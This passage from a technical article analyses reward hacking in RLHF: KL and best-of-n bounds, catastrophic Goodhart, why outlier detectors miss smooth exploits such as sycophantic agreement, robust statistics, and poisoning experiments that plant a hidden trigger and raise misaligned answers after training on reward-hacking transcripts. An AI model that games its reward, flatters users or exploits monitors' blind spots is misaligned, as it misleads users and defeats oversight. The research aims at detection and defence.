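Light selection also limits the damage, for the same reason. If the reward model's mean squared error on SFT responses is $\varepsilon^2$, then its mean squared error on best-of-n responses is at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average size of its error is at most $\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the second bound is 0.1 at $n=4$, 0.2 at $n=16$ and 0.5 at $n=100$. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that the loss in true reward can grow at nearly this rate. In its worst cases, the errors are on responses that the SFT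 model gives so rarely that they are likely to appear only among many candidates. The paper also reports the effect on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where accuracy first rose with $n$ and then fell. Even at $n=16$, the possible error of 0.2 is large enough to matter, and a detector might show nothing.

### What a small shift looks like

Reinforcement learning has no $n$, but KL divergence provides a similar limit. If we sort responses into just two groups, flagged and accepted, the divergence between the policy and the SFT model can't increase. So if a detector flags 1% of SFT responses and a share $q$ of the policy's responses, then

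$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \;\ge\; q\ln\frac{q}{0.01} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{0.99}.$$

The detector can flag at most 22% of responses at a divergence of 0.5 nats and at most 36% at 1 nat. The limit disappears at $\ln 100$, or 4.6 nats.

This is only the most a detector could flag. For a more typical case, take one feature of a response, such as its length, and measure it in standard deviations from the SFT average. Suppose the feature is normally distributed and the reward model adds a fixed amount of reward per standard deviation. The policy that maximizes the training objective multiplies the SFT probability of each response by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a normal distribution, this shifts the bell curve without changing its width. A shift of $\delta$ standard deviations gives a KL divergence of $\delta^2/2$ nats from the SFT policy.

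Shifting response length by one standard deviation produces a KL divergence of 0.5 nats. The average response is then longer than 84% of SFT responses, which users would notice. But the share of responses above the SFT model's 99th percentile rises only from 1% to about 9%. Even a detector that measured length and flagged responses above this threshold would miss about 91% of them.

Most detectors don't know which feature to watch. Consider a bigger shift, three standard deviations in one direction, at a cost of 4.5 nats. A test that knows the direction flags 75% of the responses. A chi-squared test on the Mahalanobis distance, which treats all directions alike, does worse as the number of features grows:

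| Features in the representation | Share of responses flagged at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 5% |

Noise from the other features hides the shift. With 100 features, the squared distance of an ordinary response averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14, and the threshold is near 136. The shift adds only 9 to the average. With InfoRM's 128 or more dimensions, a policy could make a large, consistent change in one dimension and barely raise the number of alarms, though a test that pools many responses would be more likely to detect it.

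### Unlimited proxy reward at almost no KL

In the cases so far, a small KL divergence has meant a small change in everything, including proxy reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that proxy reward can change greatly even when the KL divergence is small. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

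The proxy reward is $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true reward and $X$ is the reward model's error. The result depends on the tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly very high values become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability $\bar F(x)$ of exceeding $x$ eventually falls more slowly than $e^{-tx}$ for every positive $t$. Incomes and stock market returns have heavy tails, while the normal distribution has a light tail.

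If the SFT model's proxy reward is heavy-tailed, then for any target, however high, and any KL budget, however small, some policy reaches the target within the budget. To construct it, pick a very high reward $t$, raise the probability of exceeding $t$ to $c/t$, and leave all other proportions alone. These responses add at least roughly $c$ to the average reward, because each is worth more than $t$. The cost is about

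$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\ln(1/\bar F(t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the cost goes to zero as $t$ increases.

For example, suppose the chance of a reward above $t$ is $t^{-3}$, and let $c=10$. The SFT model's average reward is 1.5. With $t=1{,}000$, one in a billion of the SFT model's responses exceeds the threshold, compared with 1% of the new policy's. This adds 15 to the average reward, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of 0.15 nats. With $t=100{,}000$, one in 10,000 of the new policy's responses exceeds the threshold, which also adds 15, but the divergence is only 0.0024 nats. If the chance is instead $e^{-t}$, which has a light tail, adding 10 to the average in the same way requires a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

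Kwa and colleagues then extend the result to language models. A model writes one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text, so any distribution over responses corresponds to some policy. If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with almost no KL divergence from the SFT model also has almost the same true reward. The proxy reward can then be arbitrarily high while the policy is no better than before, which they call catastrophic Goodhart.

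Light tails are much safer, because they guarantee that a bounded KL divergence gives a bounded gain in reward. For a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the gain from $K$ nats of divergence is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. If the reward model's errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty makes the true reward rise without limit. Independence is a strong assumption, and they doubt that it holds in practice. They give an example in which the reward model errs only on responses of middling quality, with light-tailed errors that average zero. Those errors vary more than quality does, so nearly all of the highest scores go to middling responses, and selecting more strictly on the reward model's score eventually stops improving quality.

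To see which case describes real reward models, Kwa and colleagues tested two open ones, a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model and used Starling to score 16,000 short texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that might indicate a heavy tail.

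Random sampling reveals little about the extremes, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling scores highly. Llama would produce the best one they found with a log-probability of about −1,340. A policy that gave this response 1% of the time would therefore have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from Llama, yet its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. With the same divergence, a policy could instead always answer from the best 1 in 630,000 of Llama's responses.

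This is reassuring, within limits. A better search might find higher rewards, and a light-tailed proxy reward suggests light-tailed errors without proving it. The theorem also shows only that catastrophic policies exist, not that training will find them. To examine whether it does, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the reward's tails heavy in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. They raised the size of each reward to the power 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which preserves the ranking of responses but makes the highest rewards much larger. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these rewards with a KL penalty, using a stronger reward model to stand in for the true reward. As the trained model moved further from the starting model, the proxy reward generally kept climbing, while the stronger model's score rose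 and then collapsed.

The collapse didn't occur when Rényi divergence of order 2 or higher replaced KL. Rényi divergence is a family of measures that includes KL at order 1. Higher orders more heavily penalize large increases in the probability of individual responses, even when those responses remain rare. At infinite order, the divergence is the logarithm of the largest factor by which any response's probability increases. Best-of-n sampling also avoids this failure, since it depends only on the ranking and can't multiply any response's probability by more than $n$. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) bounds its Rényi divergence at every order, and the bound at infinite order is $\ln n$, which is equivalent to that $n$-fold limit.

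Zhang and colleagues also let the policy send meaningless token sequences to a reward model. Under a KL penalty, the proxy reward and an independent score again diverged, and this time the attack itself produced the heavy tail. A reward model can evidently look light-tailed on ordinary text and still give extreme rewards to inputs that a determined search will find.

### Two shapes of exploit

These results suggest that exploits come in two main shapes, and that a detector's chances depend heavily on which one it faces.

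Some exploits are rare and extreme. The SFT model almost never produces them, and the reward model overrates them so much that the policy finds them anyway. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyze a simple model of this kind. The SFT model gives a bad response with small probability $\epsilon$, and the reward model scores bad responses higher than good ones by a margin $\gamma$. After training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the share of bad responses is

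$$\frac{\epsilon\, e^{\gamma/\beta}}{1-\epsilon+\epsilon\, e^{\gamma/\beta}}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 1$, halving the penalty from $\beta = 0.2$ to $\beta = 0.1$ raises the share of bad responses from 13% to 96%. The reward model would probably have looked fine beforehand, because a sample of 100 SFT responses has a 90% chance of containing no bad ones.

Labelling more SFT responses is a poor remedy if there are many different bad responses and each label corrects only one of them. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely bad responses and $\beta=0.1$. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that, with 95% probability, 1.8 million labels on random SFT responses would still leave at least a fifth of the policy's output bad. About 20,000 labels would be enough if the sample favored responses an optimized policy might plausibly give. In the researchers' experiments on clinical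 notes and sycophancy, recalibrating the reward signal reduced hacking when it used the targeted samples but not when it used ordinary ones.

An outlier detector has an advantage here because it doesn't need examples of the bad responses. They make up only 0.1% of the SFT model's output, so a detector with a 1% false-positive rate could flag all of them, depending on the representation it uses.

The policies in Kwa's theorem are harder to detect in one respect, because the extreme responses stay rare even after training. If they occur once in 10,000 responses, a detector with a 1% false positive rate raises about 100 false alarms for each one it catches. But these responses have extreme proxy rewards, so a developer can flag any reward far above those in the reference sample. Capping the reward also works, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart. Capping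 is risky only where huge rewards are sometimes deserved, as in stock trading, where an agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to seek very large gains or avoid very large losses.

Other exploits are already common in the SFT model's responses and earn a moderate bonus. Suppose the SFT model agrees with a user's mistaken opinion in 10% of its responses, and the reward model gives agreement a bonus of 1. With $\beta=0.5$, training raises the share of these responses to 45%, with a KL divergence from the SFT model of only 0.41 nats. If the policy picks among agreeable responses in the same proportions as the SFT model did, a detector with a 1% false-positive rate can flag at most 10% of the agreeable responses, whatever representation it uses, because catching more would mean flagging more than 1% of the SFT sample. If agreeable responses look no stranger than other responses, training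 doesn't change the number of alarms.

In general, when training only reweights responses in this way, a detector with false-positive rate $\alpha$ can catch at most $\alpha/e$ of the responses from an exploit that made up a share $e$ of the SFT model's output. It can catch all of them only if the exploit was rarer than the detector's false alarms. If a smooth exploit was already common in the SFT model's output, the detector will miss most of its responses unless developers accept far more false alarms or judge more than one response at a time.

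Methods that discourage large increases in probability have a similar weakness. Huang and colleagues replace the KL penalty with one based on chi-squared divergence, which grows with the square of the increase. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version of best-of-n that penalizes candidates the base model was unlikely to write. Both methods should help against rare responses with inflated scores, but they will do little about flattery whose probability has to rise only four- or fivefold to make up much of the output.

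### How much optimization a reward model can support

The two shapes also help in reading the experiments on overoptimization, which began with Gao and colleagues in 2022. Their curve for reinforcement learning, described earlier, had a counterpart for best-of-n sampling. With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the true reward (in their setup, the gold reward model's score) followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}-\beta_{\mathrm{bon}}\,d),$$

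which peaks at $d=\alpha_{\mathrm{bon}}/(2\beta_{\mathrm{bon}})$ and then falls. They chose this formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and then tested it up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats, where it still held. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) later named the peak the "hacking threshold", the point beyond which more selection distorts the output and gains nothing in true reward.

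Larger reward models overoptimized less, and the constants in the formula changed smoothly with their size. Policy size hardly mattered. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Gao and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap between proxy and gold reward, with different implications for detection. The first is noise. If the proxy is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed error, and the two have equal variance, then half of any gain in proxy reward is error. The responses that benefit from this error need not look unusual. But noise of this kind can't make the true reward fall, so Gao and colleagues expect that the decline past the peak comes mostly from responses unlike those the reward model was trained on. They infer this from the shape of the curves and didn't examine the responses. If they're right, an outlier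 detector should do best in the late, harmful stage of training and worst in the early stage, when part of the apparent improvement is already spurious.

The experiments varied the amount of preference data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. They imagine a large pool of possible responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$. A prompt makes a random fraction $p$ of the pool relevant. After training on $M$ comparisons, a policy within $K$ nats of the base policy can gain at most

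$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The $K$ part is the light-tail limit described earlier. The other part holds because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses and give no information about the rest. About $2pM$ of the compared responses will be relevant to a given prompt, and the best of that many normal draws is at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(2pM)}$ above the average.

The useful KL budget therefore grows only with the logarithm of the data. With $p=0.01$, 600 comparisons support about 2.6 nats and 300,000 support about 8.7. Five hundred times as much data less than doubles the maximum gain, from $2.3\sigma$ to $4.2\sigma$. Beyond this budget, the policy can still raise the proxy reward, but the comparisons no longer support any gain in true reward.

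Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges. They trained much smaller proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy could reach on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, against 80% for $\sqrt{M}$ and 57% for $M$. But $\ln M$ explained 99.0%, so the evidence for slow growth is much stronger than the evidence for the square root of $\ln M$ in particular. The trend held when a third of the labels were randomly reversed. All of these tests used best-of-n or reweighted a fixed set of 8,192 responses per prompt, so they don't show whether policies trained with reinforcement learning follow the same law.

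A reward model trained on plenty of data can support several nats of real improvement, which makes outlier detection harder to use. Past 4.6 nats, a 1% detector might flag any share of the policy's responses, up to all of them. A well-trained policy could therefore set off many alarms just by being better than the SFT model.

### Why KL divergence can't tell improvement from exploitation

KL divergence is the standard measure of how far a policy has moved, but it is not a reliable measure of reward hacking. Gao and colleagues warned against using it even to compare amounts of optimization, because reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n sampling to reach the same degree of improvement or overoptimization. The two methods looked more alike when plotted against proxy reward. A policy can also drift in ways unrelated to reward, which adds KL without affecting the proxy or true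 reward, while a small, well-aimed change can alter its behavior substantially and add very little KL.

The deeper problem is that KL divergence depends only on how probabilities change. It takes no account of what the responses say. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on reward hacking in image generators, makes the point with the ratio of two outputs' probabilities under the best policy for a KL-penalized objective. In the notation used here,

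$$\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi(y_2\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y_2\mid x)}\;\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

If the SFT model was equally likely to give two responses, their relative likelihood after training depends only on the proxy reward. With $\beta=0.5$, a response that scores one point higher becomes 7.4 times as likely as the other, even if it is worse.

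The policy described earlier learned to agree with mistaken users, raising such responses from 10% to 45%. Suppose a second policy's reward model gave the same bonus for politely correcting the mistake, which the SFT model also did 10% of the time, and corrections rose to 45%. Both policies would have a KL divergence of 0.41 nats from the SFT model, and both would make their favored responses 4.5 times as likely as before. A stronger KL penalty would therefore hold back the honest policy as much as the flattering one.

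Looking at individual responses doesn't help. One could flag responses whose probability has risen the most since the SFT stage, using the same log-ratio that KL divergence averages. For the best policy under the training objective, this log-ratio is

$$\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y\mid x)} = \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} - \ln Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. It ranks the responses to a prompt exactly as the reward model does. If the reward model prefers a flattering answer to an honest one, the log-ratio does no more than repeat the mistake.

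## What the breakdown point guarantees

Reward models and outlier detectors both depend on data that may be partly bad. Robust statistics is the study of estimates that remain reliable when some of the data is wrong. Its best-known measure is the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad data that can make an estimate arbitrarily wrong. A breakdown point of 50% guarantees only that the error stays finite while most of the data is clean, so an exploit that appears in 10% of responses can still cause a large error.

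### From one bad value to half the sample

Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea to Frank Hampel's doctoral thesis of 1968, and the version for finite samples to work by David Donoho and Peter Huber in 1983. Take a sample $x$ of $n$ values and an estimator $T$, such as the mean. An adversary replaces up to $k$ of the values with anything at all, which gives a new sample $y$. The breakdown point is

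$$\varepsilon^*(T,x) = \frac{1}{n}\,\min\Big\{k : \sup_{y}\,|T(y)-T(x)| = \infty\Big\}.$$

The mean has a breakdown point of $1/n$, the lowest possible value. Raising one of 1,000 reward scores by a million raises their average by 1,000, and that one score can change without limit.

The median's breakdown point is about 1/2. *Rejoinder to "Breakdown and Groups"* (Davies and Gather, 2005) illustrates this with 20 values from a standard normal distribution and an adversary who wants to raise the median to 100. The adversary moves values about 200 units to the right, one at a time. After nine moves the median is still near zero. The tenth move raises it to about 100, because the median of 20 values is the average of the tenth and eleventh in order, and the eleventh is now one of the moved values.

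### Why half is the ceiling

The mean and the median are translation-equivariant: adding a constant to every value adds the same constant to the estimate. This is a natural requirement for a measure of the centre, since the answer shouldn't depend on where the scale has its zero. It also rules out any breakdown point above 1/2 when $n$ is even (for odd $n$, the limit is one value more than half). Davies and Gather illustrate this limit with a six-point sample, $S_\lambda$, which contains 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and the same three values with $\lambda$ added to each.

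Suppose the original sample is 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and any three other values. An adversary can replace those three with copies of the first three shifted up by $\lambda$, which gives $S_\lambda$. Shifting the copies down instead gives $S_\lambda$ moved down by $\lambda$. A translation-equivariant estimator's estimates for these two samples differ by exactly $\lambda$, so at least one is $\lambda/2$ or more away from the original estimate. Since $\lambda$ can be arbitrarily large, changing three of the six values is enough to break any such estimator. The two halves of $S_\lambda$ have the same shape, and nothing in the data indicates which half is clean.

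The argument works only if the halves match exactly. If the shifted copy of 1.5 is $1.51+\lambda$ instead of $1.5+\lambda$, the median still breaks down, but Davies and Gather note that it is easy to define equivariant estimators that don't. They also point out that if a small part of the data lies very close to a straight line, it may be possible to find that part even when 99% of the data is noise. So a clean minority can be recovered if it has some structure that the rest lacks. It is hard to think of a comparable structure that all honest responses share and flattering ones lack.

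Dropping equivariance makes a breakdown point of 1 easy to reach. Davies and Gather take the ordinary least-squares slope of a line and cut it off at $-n$ and $n$, where $n$ is the sample size. No data can push the result outside that range, so it never breaks down. Their rejoinder discusses a simpler case, a rule that German insurers must assume a male life expectancy of 75 whatever their records show. Bad records can't move this estimate. An estimate of 65 would be just as resistant to bad records, but it would be ruinous for the insurers because it is so far from how long people live. Average reward also has a breakdown point of 1 whenever scores lie between 0 and 1, yet corrupting 30% of the scores can move it by as much as 0.3.

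### How wrong an estimate can be before it breaks

Adrover and Ruiz (2025), in *Bias robustness of depth estimators in multivariate settings*, recommend the maximum bias as a more informative measure than the breakdown point. The maximum bias is the largest error that a given share $\varepsilon$ of bad data can cause in an unlimited sample. The breakdown point is the share at which the maximum bias becomes infinite.

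For the median of a standard normal distribution, the worst case puts all the bad values on one side. The new median $m$ has to leave half of all values below it, and those are all clean, so

$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\Phi(m) = \tfrac12, \qquad m = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $\Phi(m)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $m$.

| Share of bad values | Largest shift of the median, in standard deviations |
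|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.14 |
| 20% | 0.32 |
| 30% | 0.57 |
| 40% | 0.97 |
| 49% | 2.1 |

Bad values can shift the median without being extreme. With 10% contamination, the median moves by 0.14 standard deviations whether the bad values sit at 0.2 or at a million, because it matters only that they are above the median. The mean moves less when contamination is mild, by only 0.05 if the bad 10% sit at 0.5. The median moves less than the mean only when the bad values lie more than about 1.4 standard deviations out. Robust estimates are designed for extreme values, and against a smooth exploit they can be slightly worse than ordinary ones.

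Huber proved in 1964 that no translation-equivariant estimator has a smaller maximum bias than the median. This is because two different clean populations can produce the same contaminated data. For example, two normal distributions with means 0.28 apart overlap so much that an adversary who controls 10% of the data can make the two mixtures identical by adding values to each. Someone who sees only the mixture can't tell which population it came from, so any estimate is off by at least 0.14 for one of them. More data doesn't help, because it only describes the mixture more precisely.

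This irreducible error depends on what we can assume about the clean data. Up to constant factors, *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (2025) gives it as $\varepsilon$ for normal data, $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ for data whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's, and $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ for data with only a finite variance. At 1% contamination, these are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.1 standard deviations. The last figure is larger because data with a finite variance can include a rare, extreme group that is genuine. If 1% of honest responses lie 10 standard deviations out on some feature, they move its mean by 0.1 standard deviations, and an adversary could plant a group that looks the same. Language model responses may well contain such groups, so the error for normal data is probably too low for them.

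### A shift with no distant points

Using many features at once creates a problem that a detector with a single feature doesn't have. In $d$ dimensions, a typical point from a standard normal distribution lies about $\sqrt d$ from the centre, since each feature adds about 1 to the squared distance. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) describes how an adversary can move the mean by $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ by placing a share $\varepsilon$ of the points at this typical distance, all in the same direction.

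With 10,000 features and 1% contamination, the bad points can move the mean by one standard deviation and still all pass a chi-squared test that uses the clean mean and covariance. For example, they could all have the value 1 on every feature. None would be unusual on any single feature, and each would lie at a distance of 100 from the centre, which is typical of clean points. They would stand out only along the direction they share, where they would be 100 standard deviations from the centre.

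Taking the median of each feature separately makes the problem slightly worse. Each median moves by about 0.0127, and over 10,000 features these shifts combine to 1.27 standard deviations, compared with 1 for the mean. *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2016) explains why other natural methods fail too. Maximum likelihood gives the ordinary mean when the assumed distribution is normal. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data, can still be off by an amount proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt d$.

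The Tukey median avoids this growth with dimension. It is the point that maximizes the smallest share of the data that any plane through it leaves on one side. But computing it exactly is intractable in high dimensions, and its breakdown point is only 1/3. The feature-by-feature median has a higher breakdown point of 1/2, but it is much less accurate at 1% contamination.

### How spectral filters find the shared direction

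Diakonikolas and colleagues found the first efficient algorithms whose error doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Their key observation is that bad points can't move the mean far without leaving a trace in the variance. To move it by $\delta$, a share $\varepsilon$ of the points must lie on average $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in the direction of the shift. This adds at least about

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{\delta}{\varepsilon}\right)^2 = \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon}$$

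to the variance in that direction. In the example with 10,000 features, the variance rises from 1 to about 100.

A spectral filter looks for this excess. It computes the data's covariance matrix and finds the direction of greatest variance, the matrix's top eigenvector. If the variance in that direction is close to what clean data would have, the ordinary mean must be nearly right, and the algorithm returns it. Otherwise, the filter projects every point onto that direction, removes points at the extremes, and starts again. It inevitably removes some clean points, but in the basic version the cutoff rule ensures that at least two-thirds of the points removed are bad, so each round leaves the data cleaner. For roughly normal data with a known covariance, the final error is at most proportional to $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, even if the adversary saw the clean data before corrupting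 it.

The filter looks only for what Diakonikolas and Kane call the "consequential outliers", those that substantially change the estimate. Bad points scattered in random directions mostly cancel out in the mean, and it may be impossible to tell them from clean ones. The filter therefore suits estimating a mean accurately, but catching bad responses requires more, because a response can mislead a user without shifting any average.

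The method also needs a lot of data. Estimating the mean takes about $d/\varepsilon^2$ samples, which is 12,800 for 128 features and 10% contamination, before a constant factor. A Mahalanobis detector also needs the covariance, for which Diakonikolas and colleagues require about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ samples, or 1.6 million, before constant and logarithmic factors.

### Bad preference labels

The most obvious place for corruption to enter RLHF is the human comparisons. Bukharin and colleagues' method, R³M, gives each comparison $i$ its own correction $\delta_i \ge 0$ and fits

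$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + \delta_i\big).$$

A positive correction explains away a label that the reward model disagrees with. Each unit of correction costs $\lambda$, which keeps most corrections at zero. If $g_i$ is the gap in reward between the labelled winner and loser, the best correction is

$$\delta_i = \max\big\{\ln(1/\lambda - 1) - g_i,\; 0\big\}.$$

With $\lambda=0.1$, every label whose gap is below 2.2 receives a correction. If a label's winner scores three points lower than its loser, the slope of the loss at that label is 0.95 in ordinary training, close to the maximum of 1, so the label strongly affects the reward model. The correction reduces the slope to 0.1, the same as for every other label with a gap below 2.2. The effect of these labels therefore depends on how many favor each side, not on how badly each one disagrees. A median limits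 the effect of extreme values in much the same way.

Bukharin and colleagues tested R³M on simulated robots, scaling the scores so that training on the true reward scored 1. In one test, they reversed the labels on the clearest comparisons. With 6.25% of labels reversed, ordinary training scored 0.94 on a running robot called HalfCheetah and R³M scored 0.90. With 25% reversed, ordinary training scored 0.09 and R³M scored 0.21. R³M usually helped, but neither method worked well when only three-quarters of the labels were correct.

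They also adapted R³M to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. Using the original human labels, they compared each policy with the model it started from, with Claude 3 as judge. R³M raised the win rate from 60% to 64% on dialogue and from 58% to 62% on summarization. It applied corrections to 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summarization labels. Claude 3 agreed with those labels less often than with the others, which suggests that many of them were mistakes.

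The dialogue data was HH-RLHF, in which an estimated 39% of comparisons are noisy, as mentioned earlier. The large difference suggests that the two methods count different things. R³M treats a label as an outlier only if it conflicts with what the other labels imply, so it can't detect an error that most annotators make.

It could even make such an error worse. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer a flattering answer to an honest one, and the dataset contains many comparisons of this kind. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit gives the flattering answer a lead of 0.41, which correctly predicts that 60% of people will choose it. With $\lambda=0.1$, R³M treats the 40% who preferred honesty as outliers. The lead $g$ then grows until the two groups balance,

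$$0.6\,\sigma(-g) = 0.4\,\lambda,$$

which gives $g=2.64$ and a predicted share of 93%. If the policy then trains with a KL penalty of $\beta=0.5$, the odds of flattery over honesty rise 196-fold instead of 2.25-fold. The exact figures depend on $\lambda$, which developers tune, but any setting below 0.6 would exaggerate the majority's preference in this example.

Bukharin and colleagues' guarantee avoids this case by requiring the share of bad labels to approach zero as the dataset grows. If the share stays constant, their error bound contains a term that more data doesn't shrink. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) allows a constant share of flipped labels but assumes it is below one half. Ni and Lai's algorithm takes an upper limit on the number of flips as input, and a developer would have to guess that limit.

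Random errors are much less harmful than shared ones. If a share $\eta$ of labels is flipped at random, the majority's lead over 50% is multiplied by $1-2\eta$, so it halves at $\eta=25\%$. The preferred answer stays the same until $\eta$ reaches 50%. This fits Wu's finding that swapping labels hardly changed a reward model's accuracy at first but shrank the average gap between its scores for chosen and rejected responses. The gap halved at 16% swapped labels for one reward model and 33% for another. The correlation between reward and length also rose, from 0.16 on the original labels to 0.39 when half were swapped.

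Correct labels may not even be the majority. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compared human labels with the true reward in two datasets of a simulated robot hand manipulating a pen. The labels contradicted the reward 55% of the time in one dataset and 60% in the other. Guessing would give about 50%, so the annotators may have been judging something other than what the reward measured. If so, a robust method would recover the annotators' criterion, because most of the labels reflect it.

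### When clean data strengthens the poison

Breakdown points measure danger by the share of data that is bad, so adding clean data should always help. It does help for a mean, but Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that adding clean data can make a neural network worse.

In one experiment, researchers instructed Qwen3-8B, an open language model, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They trained a fresh copy of the model on 5,000 of these lists, none of which contained any German, and the copy never answered in German. They then trained another copy on the same lists plus 100,000 that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. Although the bad data (the lists written for Michael) now made up less than 5% of the total, this copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time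 and never did so for anyone else. When the researchers fixed the total at 30,000 lists, the effect peaked at 30% bad data and vanished at 100%.

The same thing happened with examples of reward hacking. Clarke and colleagues took transcripts in which an assistant games a grading criterion, and added a system prompt saying the assistant's only goal was to pass the grading script. Developers use such "inoculation prompts" in the hope that the model will connect the bad behavior with the instruction and behave well without it. After training on these transcripts alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. When the transcripts made up only 20% of the training set and the rest were ordinary answers to similar tasks, 15.7% of answers under that prompt were misaligned. Under a normal prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so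 testing only with normal prompts would have missed the change.

Their explanation is that the bad examples alone are ambiguous. The number task and the name Michael always appear together, so the model can't tell which one goes with German, and training tends to attribute the trait to the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name show that the task isn't responsible. In their simplified regression model, the share of the trait that shows up in ordinary conversation with Michael is

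$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+q\,n_c)},$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, $q$ measures how similar their tasks are, and $a$ and $c$ are constants. With $n_p=5{,}000$, $q=1$ and the illustrative values $a=50$ and $c=1{,}500$, $L$ rises from 3% with no clean data to 76% with 100,000 clean examples. With unrelated clean data, $q$ is 0 and $L$ stays at 3%. The reward-hacking experiment roughly agrees, since replacing the ordinary answers with school mathematics problems brought the misalignment rate down to 6.0%.

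These results come from small models and constructed datasets, and one model did learn the German trait from poisoned lists alone when it had at least 50,000 of them. But they show that the share of bad data can't measure harm by itself. Clean values dilute bad ones in a mean because a mean is a single number for all the data, whereas a network can learn different behavior for different inputs. Clean data may even help it learn which inputs should get the bad behavior.

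### When most responses are exploits

Robust statistics is weakest on the policy's own responses, because training can spread an exploit to most of them. In the earlier example of a policy that learned to agree with mistaken users, agreement reached 45% of responses with $\beta=0.5$ and 58% with $\beta=0.4$. At 58%, a detector that uses the policy's current responses as its baseline would treat honest disagreement as the outlier. Replacing the mean with the median wouldn't help, because most of the responses used to compute it would contain the exploit.

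*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies what can be recovered when only a share $\alpha$ of the data is good and $\alpha$ may be below one half. In general, no algorithm can reliably return a single accurate answer, for the same reason as in the six-point sample. But an algorithm can return a short list of candidates, at least one of which is close to the truth. Intuitively, bad data similar to the good data can't do much harm, while bad data that differs a lot forms a separate cluster. A small set of verified examples can then identify the right candidate, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

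For a policy whose responses fall into distinct groups, this suggests having people read a few responses from each group. It works less well for smooth exploits. When estimating a mean, the best candidate's error is about $1/\sqrt\alpha$ standard deviations, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If 20% of responses are honest, that is 2.2 standard deviations, so a flattering group closer than this to the honest one might not get its own entry on the list. The verified examples also have to be right, because reviewers who prefer the flattering answer would choose the wrong candidate.

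### A contaminated reference sample

Outlier detectors usually avoid the majority problem by using SFT responses as the standard. These are treated as verified data, although usually nobody has checked them for exploits. Most are probably free of any given exploit, so robust statistics should help most here.

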